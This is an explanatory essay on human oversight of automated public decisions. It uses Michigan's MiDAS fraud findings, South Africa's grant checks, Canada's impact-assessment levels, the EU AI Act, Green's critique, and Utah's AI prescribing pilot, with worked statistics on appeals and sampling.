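Agencies often publish the share of appeals that succeed, and critics often treat it as a measure of how bad the decisions are. Two invented agencies with the same success rate show the problem:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
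|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 800 | 50 |
| Wronged people who appeal | 40 (5%) | 40 (80%) |
| Rightly refused people who appeal | 10 | 10 |
| Successful appeals | 32 of 50 (64%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 768 | 18 |

The two agencies have identical appeal statistics, but Agency A leaves more than 40 times as many people wrongly refused. Nobody could tell them apart without knowing r, which an agency can't work out from its appeals because wrongly refused people who don't appeal look the same as people who accept a correct decision. The figures for aged care reviews in Australia have this weakness, as does the 90% figure in the complaint against UnitedHealth.

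A low success rate is no easier to interpret. It may mean that the decisions are good, or that the reviewers can't change them.

### An explanation that helps someone appeal

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. She asked the agency how it had reached that result. The information it gave her indicated that her credit was good, so it did not help explain the refusal.

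In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on the GDPR right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The court held that the organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation isn't enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

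When a letter explains a refusal, the recorded value matters as much as the value that would have changed the outcome. For example, a lender might write, "We recorded your monthly income as €1,700. At €1,900 we would have accepted you." An applicant who earns €1,900 can see the mistake and prove it with a payslip. She might not notice it if the letter said only that a higher income would have helped.

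A lender giving this kind of explanation can disclose the least embarrassing combination of changes, because a model with 200 inputs usually has many that would alter the result. Such explanations are also better at exposing wrong data than a wrong rule. A Robodebt letter could have stated accurately that a lower annual income would have removed the debt, without revealing that averaging was unlawful.

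The court also dealt with trade secrets, which SCHUFA had cited when it withheld its weights. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't generally exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This is a reasonable compromise because the customer may still never see the formula, but the authority or court decides what she may know.

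An organisation normally has a month to answer a request for information under the GDPR, and can extend this by two months if the request is complex. If Keane had 30 days to appeal, the explanation might arrive after the deadline and lose much of its benefit. The agency would do better to include the explanation in the refusal letter.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Claimants accused of benefit fraud by MiDAS, a Michigan program, had several stages of appeal. They could ask the agency to reconsider, then go to an administrative law judge, ask for a rehearing, appeal to a commission, and finally go to a state court. A federal appeals court described these stages in its 2023 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, published by FindLaw. But if a claimant didn't take the first step within 30 days, the fraud finding became final.

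Many claimants never saw the questionnaires that came before a finding. The claimants alleged that people had ten days to reply before MiDAS treated their silence as fraud, according to a summary by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in an earlier ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*. Some questionnaires went to dormant online accounts, because MiDAS searched six years of old claims and many of the accused had long since stopped receiving benefits. The state's auditor confirmed some of the problems. InsuranceNewsNet reports that the audit found the agency had repeatedly sent notices to wrong addresses, even after letters came back undeliverable, and had given people too little detail to defend themselves. The agency agreed with the findings.

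Patti Jo Cahoo said she learned of a 2014 fraud finding only in 2015, when the agency turned down her new application for benefits. The appeals court found that the agency had sent her and each of the other three remaining plaintiffs a questionnaire and two notices. Both accounts can be true, since she may not have read what the agency sent. The court ruled for the two supervisors still being sued because no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were unlawful. It didn't decide whether the notices were constitutional.

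People who did appeal faced a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). That summer the agency took back 8,500 cases from the judges for its own staff to review. By September they had reviewed 7,328 and confirmed fraud in 582, or about 8%, according to FOX 17 (2015).

What makes Michigan so informative is that the agency later re-examined the findings nobody had appealed. The best-known result, that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time, comes from an early, partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts: 20,965 of 22,427 findings turned out not to be fraud. The complete results appeared in August 2017, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review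 of fraud determination cases*:

| Findings that nobody appealed | Cases reviewed | Fraud finding reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The proper comparison is therefore 85% with 44%. Comparing 93% with 44%, as people sometimes do, exaggerates the difference because it mixes a partial review with a complete one.

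Even the smaller gap doesn't prove that investigators halved the error rate, because the cases referred to them may have been different. The investigators also seem to have repeated one of the program's worst mistakes. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results for cases with some staff involvement and attributes 72% of the reversals to averaging wages over a whole quarter, the same error as in Robodebt but over a shorter period.

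In most reversals, the agency concluded that the claimant had been overpaid but hadn't intended fraud. She still had to repay the money, but no longer owed the fraud penalty of four times that amount. For a $2,000 overpayment, this meant owing $2,000 instead of $10,000.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of rs. The review reversed about 44,000 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases, and staff had cleared about 6,700 of the cases they took back from the judges. Even if claimants won all 4,955 and the two groups don't overlap, appeals account for at most about a fifth of the overturned findings. About four fifths or more of these people would therefore have kept a fraud finding if the agency had waited for them to appeal.

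The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and in 2017 was refunding more than $20.8 million. A court did not give final approval to a $20 million compensation settlement until January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). By the agency's own account, computer errors had led to false accusations against about 40,000 people, but the settlement covers only those who had to pay or lost tax refunds without a chance to be heard (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023). The claimants' law firm puts the number of claimants at more than 3,000 in *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*. One of its lawyers told Bridge Michigan that they would all receive "more than 100 percent of their losses". That is a good financial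 result, but it came more than eight years after the last automatic finding, and Cahoo says she had been evicted in the meantime.

### South Africa's appeal on the same data

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults with almost no income. About 8 million people receive it. The government launched it in May 2020 and has used automatic checks to decide who qualifies. Software searches for the applicant in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and checks with the banks how much money came into the applicant's account. It rejects the application if more than R624 came in during a month.

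The bank check doesn't show what a deposit was for. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, mentions temporary loans and money received on someone else's behalf. Suppose a woman's brother sends her R700 towards their mother's funeral. The software treats the money as her income and refuses the grant.

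She could appeal online to an independent tribunal within 90 days, but the regulations barred her from submitting any evidence or information that she had not provided with her application. When she applied, she couldn't have known that she would need to explain the R700, and the online form had no place to upload her brother's letter anyway. The tribunal would see the same deposit and the same limit, so even independent and conscientious members had little chance of reaching a different result.

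Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the system and, in January 2025, won most of their case in the Gauteng High Court (*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, 2025). The court struck down the ban on new evidence by deleting the word "not" from "may not submit". It also declared the database and bank checks and the online-only application rule invalid. By then the government had conceded that the appeal was too narrow.

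The National Treasury defended the checks as necessary to prevent fraud and waste, and argued that a wider appeal would correct mistaken refusals. It makes sense to automate the first check, because 14 million people applied in March 2023 and 5.7 million were refused. Spending ten minutes on each refusal would have taken 950,000 hours, or about 600 staff working for a year. But the court pointed out that an appeal takes time, and these applicants need the money for food. Relying on appeals also assumes that people will make them. The challengers gave the court a 2021 estimate that the system was rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. Even if a quarter of those rejected appealed and all of them won, more than 3 million would still go without the money.

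The parties agreed that between 10% and 15% of successful applicants still went unpaid each month, and the court ordered the social security agency to produce a plan to fix this.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the challengers told the judges the databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time and 99% of applicants' appeals failed. They called these figures a "massive red flag". The 99% figure shows how little the applicants' appeals could correct. If a third of 1,000 appellants were eligible and only ten won, s was at most about 3%. The figure alone would not prove that the refusals were wrong, because an honest tribunal confined to the same data would also reject nearly everyone.

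The government's main argument was that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. That estimate is a poor guide to the cost of letting people submit evidence, because the order also requires the government to plan for higher payments and a higher income limit.

*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled by 25 November, when officials told Parliament they couldn't finalise a planned basic income policy without the judgment. An appeal normally suspends a High Court order in South Africa, so people refused the grant this year can't count on the wider appeal process that the High Court ordered and the government accepted in principle.

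### Appeals compared with a random sample

An agency can have officials recheck randomly chosen decisions without waiting for complaints, as Finnish Customs does. In the earlier example, Agency A had 800 wrong refusals among 10,000. If officials recheck 500 at random, about 40 will be wrong, and reviewers who catch 80% of errors will correct 32. Appeals corrected the same number with 50 reviews. Appeals are ten times as efficient at correcting individual mistakes because people who know they have been wronged identify their own cases.

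But the sample can measure the error rate, which appeals can't. Finding 32 errors in 500 files suggests a rate of about 6.4%, or 8% once the agency allows for the errors its reviewers miss. Depending on which files were drawn, the 6.4% could easily have come out anywhere between 4% and 9%. The same exercise at Agency B would find about two errors, which would clearly distinguish the two agencies even though their appeal figures were identical.

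A sample can also help an agency correct decisions outside it. If 20 of the 32 errors involved a missing doctor's letter, like Keane's, the agency could search all 10,000 refusals for files without one and contact those claimants. If the sample is typical, that would reach about 500 wrongly refused people, most of whom would never have appealed. An agency could also look for patterns in its appeals, but it would miss any fault that mostly affects people who don't appeal.

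If officials draw the sample after the appeal deadline, they can also estimate r by counting how many of the wronged people in it appealed. Two out of 40 would be a strong sign that the letters or the deadline aren't working. But the people in the sample then wait longer for their money, so it may be better to check most files straight away and leave only a small group until after the deadline.

If officials review a random 500 of 10,000 files, Keane has a 5% chance that anybody will look at hers and no way to improve it, so she also needs the right to request a review. The reviewers need new evidence too. If they reread the South African refusals using the same bank records, they would confirm most of them, so they would have to phone applicants and ask what the deposits were for. A few hundred such calls would have given both sides in that case a better figure.

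Michigan's program ran for nearly two years, but checking a very small sample of the computer's fraud findings in the first months would have been enough to show that most were wrong. If officials had picked 20 at random and asked employers for weekly wages and claimants for their side, an 85% reversal rate implies that they would have reversed about 17.

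## Setting the level of human involvement before a system is used

Human involvement is easiest to plan before a system starts. Checking 20 of Michigan's fraud findings, for example, would have helped only if somebody had planned to do it. Several governments make organisations decide in advance what role people will play. Canada bases that decision on a points score and the EU on a list of uses. A pilot in Utah withdraws doctors in stages as an AI system builds up a record.

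### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019. Before a federal department starts using a system, it must complete a questionnaire and publish the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches these requirements to them:

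| Level | Score | Who makes the final decision | Outside review | Staff training | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | Software may | None | None | No special approval |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | Software may | One expert | Written documentation | No special approval |
| III, high | 51–75% | A person | One expert | Documentation and courses | The department's top official |
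| IV, very high | 76–100% | A person | Two experts | Documentation and recurring courses | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the directive was amended in June 2025 to strengthen monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. The government's earlier *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed wording that would let people override the software even at the two lower levels. Departments would also have to record overrides and complaints and use them to find faults.

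The directive still applies to a system when an official is added to the process, whereas adding one can take a system outside Article 22. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to any software that contributes to a decision, including software that produces a summary for an officer to read. Veterans Affairs Canada therefore published an assessment of a tool that only summarises disability claims, although its employees make every final decision.

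### A fishing licence and a disability benefit

Two invented systems show how the scoring works. One renews recreational fishing licences under simple rules, and the other uses a predictive model to decide disability claims like Keane's.

| Area | Maximum | Fishing licence | Disability benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 3 | 13 |
| System | 17 | 4 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 1 | 1 |
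| Impact on people | 52 | 9 | 36 |
| Data | 55 | 15 | 28 |
| Total | 169 | 32 (19%) | 96 (57%) |

The licence system is at Level I, so software can decide alone. The benefit system is at Level III, so Osei has to make the final decision.

But a department that earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk can deduct 15% from its risk score. Public Services and Procurement Canada used this deduction to lower one system's score from 54 to 46, which didn't change its level on the present scale. In the invented example, the deduction lowers the score from 96 to about 82, or 48%. That drops the benefit system to Level II, so software may now refuse Keane without Osei's involvement. The department could have earned the points by consulting experts, keeping an audit trail and protecting privacy, which are worthwhile but don't replace a person who can look for Keane's missing letter.

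The weights are also questionable, because the questions about impact carry fewer points than the questions about data. A system with the worst possible score for impact and no points elsewhere would reach only 31%, which is Level II. Departments that don't know an answer are supposed to select the option with the lowest score, so a department that has never studied whether its refusals do lasting harm can score lower than one that has. To avoid both problems, any system that can refuse or stop a person's main income should start at Level III, whatever its total score.

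A published assessment shows how much a system's impact level depends on the department's own answers. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concern a model that sorts requests to recalculate unemployment benefits, which number about 300,000 a year. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department can close the files where nothing would change. The department answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable and that the stakes were not very high. The system scored 30 points, which placed it in Level I.

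The department says the model is 90% accurate at identifying claims where the benefit would stay the same. If this means 90% of the files it closes needed no change, 10,000 of every 100,000 closures are wrong, and some of those claimants are owed money. If it means the model finds 90% of the files that needed no change, the figure doesn't measure how many underpaid people the model misses. Officials check some closed files at random and recalculate a claim if the claimant asks. But Level I requires no outside review, so the department didn't need an independent expert to examine what the 90% meant.

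### Whether departments comply

Compliance was poor at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a Globe and Mail report that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* now lists assessments for systems that help process refugee sponsorships and veterans' disability benefits, among others. But publication has been uneven. Nearly half of the published assessments concerned the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum's 2024 article *AI Governance on the Ground*.

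In November 2025 the government published a register of 409 AI systems in 42 departments and agencies. The number of assessments divided by 409 is not a compliance rate, because many of these systems play no part in decisions about people. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The register described what the technology could do but largely left out the training and discretion of the people who use it, so someone refused a benefit can't learn from such an entry whether an official could have decided otherwise. The researchers studied the entries but did not audit the systems, so their work is evidence of poor disclosure, not of poor oversight.

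The directive applies to about 97 institutions but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays child benefits as well as collecting tax. Existing systems had longer to comply, until 24 June 2026 according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems mainly by their purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. It also covers credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, recruitment, promotion, dismissal and the triage of emergency patients. Other medical AI is high-risk if it is part of a device that needs outside certification. A system on the list can be exempt if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people.

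Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, guard against automation bias, reject or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the systems, and to tell people when a system helps make decisions about them.

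Neither article requires a person to approve each decision. Under the AI Act, an agency could let a high-risk model refuse claimants while a trained supervisor watches, though Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply. Dividing the duties also creates a weakness, because the designer can supply a clear "reject" button, but the agency decides whether Osei has two minutes or 20 to consider using it, and Article 26 sets no minimum.

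Article 27 of the EU AI Act comes closest to Canada's questionnaire. Before first using a system, public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders that score credit, and life and health insurers must assess its effect on fundamental rights. They must describe whom it affects, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong, and then notify a regulator. Most private employers are exempt. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Dutch city, describes the Dutch version of this assessment as an aid to reflection within an organisation, not a strict compliance tool for outside auditors. An agency may therefore complete the form correctly even if the oversight it describes is poor.

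These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies need would not be ready in time. That is a fair reason to delay the design requirements, but a benefits agency can train its officials and give them authority without technical standards.

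### The US federal rules

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and arrange suitable human oversight. People affected should have access to human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example if it would seriously impede critical operations.

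| | Canada | EU | US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings stricter duties | A high score | A listed purpose or a regulated product | AI as a principal basis for a significant decision |
| Rules written entirely by people | Covered, except straightforward criteria from the law | Not covered | Not covered |
| A person must make every final decision | At Levels III and IV | No | No |

Robodebt ran on a rule that people wrote, so neither the AI Act nor the US memorandum would have covered it. Canada's directive probably would have, because the statute didn't tell officials to average a person's income. Systems without AI can do great harm, so a government that regulates only AI needs another way to check them.

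### Green's case against relying on oversight

All these rules assume that human oversight can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) found the same assumption in 41 policies. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that most of the research contradicts this assumption, since people tend to follow bad advice and override good advice.

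Green also argues that promising oversight makes it easier to adopt a poor system. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it can't change any sentence. If it can, its accuracy matters, and a judge's discretion doesn't make it more accurate.

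Human oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks those who chose and sold it bear more responsibility than the detective who used it.

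He proposes replacing the promise of oversight with two stages of approval. In the first, the agency has to justify the system in writing. Some uses would be banned outright, and Green counts police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the role of software depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests support the software:

| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
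|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy software | Mainly or only software | Mainly people, with software where research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy software | Mainly people, with software where research shows a benefit | Only people |

Adding up Keane's points belongs in the top left box, while deciding whether to make an exception for the man who can walk 200 metres only once a day belongs on the right. If people and software will work together, the agency must also test them together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with real officials. It must also plan how to keep monitoring the combination after launch.

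In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and can't use the system until the public or an elected body approves it. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. For federal agencies, he suggests the existing procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and responds to them.

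### Cost, delay and capacity

The evidence stage need not cost much, which partly answers the objection that the whole process is too expensive. An agency could give 50 officials 40 old files each, with known answers, and show the software's recommendation to a random half of the officials. At five minutes a file, that takes about 167 hours of staff time, which is very little for a national benefits agency. A town of 20,000 people may not have 50 officials, so it would need to rely on tests by a larger agency with similar cases and working conditions.

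Delay is a more serious problem because people go on suffering from the old system's mistakes. Suppose a new system would prevent 40 wrongful refusals of benefit a month if it works but cause 200 a month if it doesn't, and that without testing nobody would notice the failure for a year. Testing for six months would allow 240 wrongful refusals if the system is good, but prevent 2,400 if it is bad and the test stops it. On these numbers, testing is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above about 9%. After Robodebt and Michigan, few agencies could confidently claim that their chance of failure is lower. For a small change to a proven system, the delay may not be justified.

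Green's default also favours the officials already in place, because an agency would have to prove that software improves decisions but not that its present officials decide well. Coglianese and Lai would object that a biased or inconsistent office is no safer just because it is familiar. The solution is to include a group of officials working alone in the test, so that it also measures the old system.

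Agencies may lack the skills to write a good justification, but Canada's experience suggests that they can learn. IT departments often handled the early assessments there, and officials told World Privacy Forum that quality improved when lawyers and subject specialists joined in. In the Netherlands, de Troya and colleagues held workshops, interviews and surveys about a rule-based tool that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. The eight participants came from a city's staff, its ombudsmen and campaigning organisations. They helped identify dangers that the city's public register alone didn't reveal, including a lack of ways to contest wrong decisions. Outside scrutiny can therefore be useful without being expensive, although consulting eight people does not amount to democratic approval.

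The case for the approval stage is weaker. Voters and councillors can approve a system that is cruel to an unpopular group, and an elected government backed Robodebt. Publishing Robodebt's averaging rule would have done more good than holding a vote. If an agency doesn't have time for both the test and the vote, it should skip the vote.

European regulators have moved partway towards Green's position. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats human oversight as one of several controls, alongside robust procedures. But the AI Act still doesn't expressly require an agency to show that its own officials catch errors.

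### Utah's prescribing pilots

An agency can also reduce human approval as evidence builds up from a system's use. In a state-approved pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026, AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

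Suppose the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions. If p is the true rate of serious errors, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so a clean run rules out a rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of patients:

| Patients without a serious error | Rate it rules out at 95% confidence |
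|---|---|
| 100 | Above about 3% |
| 500 | Above about 0.6% |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% |

A system that makes a serious error with 1 patient in 100 would still have a 37% chance of passing the first stage. If the true rate were just under 3%, about 12 of the next 400 patients could receive a seriously wrong prescription before a doctor looked at it.

Even the 3% figure holds only if the physician notices every serious error and later patients resemble the first 100. If the physician notices only half the serious errors, finding none rules out only a rate above about 6%. Later patients may also differ from the first 100. Doctors avoid some acne creams during pregnancy, for example. If five of the first 100 patients were pregnant, five correct prescriptions would rule out only an error rate above about 45% for pregnant patients. And if all 100 came in the first fortnight, the physician would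 judge the prescriptions before anyone knew how the patients' skin had reacted.

### How far to automate treatment

Whether 100 patients are enough depends on how much harm a mistake can do. Acne is a sensible place to start because Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so most errors should cause irritation or a few wasted weeks. For a blood thinner, where a wrong dose can kill, a possible error rate of 3% would be far too high, and even 3,000 cases without an error might not justify removing the doctor.

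The best argument for automating such treatment is access. Patients who can't get an appointment for two months go untreated in the meantime, and doctors who don't have to see routine acne can see sicker patients. AI systems have also diagnosed difficult written cases better than generalists. But prescribing from a short list to real patients is a different task, and patients may describe as acne what a doctor would recognise as another disease. The pilot would be more informative if physicians also treated a comparable group without the AI. If they made serious errors with 2% of patients, it would make little sense to require a rate of 0.1% from the software and leave people waiting.

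Wrong approvals are also more dangerous in prescribing than in paying benefits. Wrongly refusing Keane benefits usually does more harm than wrongly paying her, so software can safely do more of the approving, but a wrongly approved medicine can injure someone. It would be better to require a doctor's approval permanently for pregnant patients, children and people who take several other drugs, and to remove that requirement only for other patients.

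The weekly sample has to be large enough to catch a system that gets worse. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and an update raises the serious-error rate to 5%, the chance of seeing at least one such error in the first week is 64%. If the rate rises only to 1%, the chance is 18%. The system should therefore return to the first stage after a substantial update. Canada similarly requires a new assessment after a significant modification.

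The state should also decide in advance what happens if the physician finds a serious error. If there is one among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could be as high as about 4.7%. To bring that limit back down to 3%, the physician would have to approve prescriptions for nearly 60 more patients without finding another serious error.
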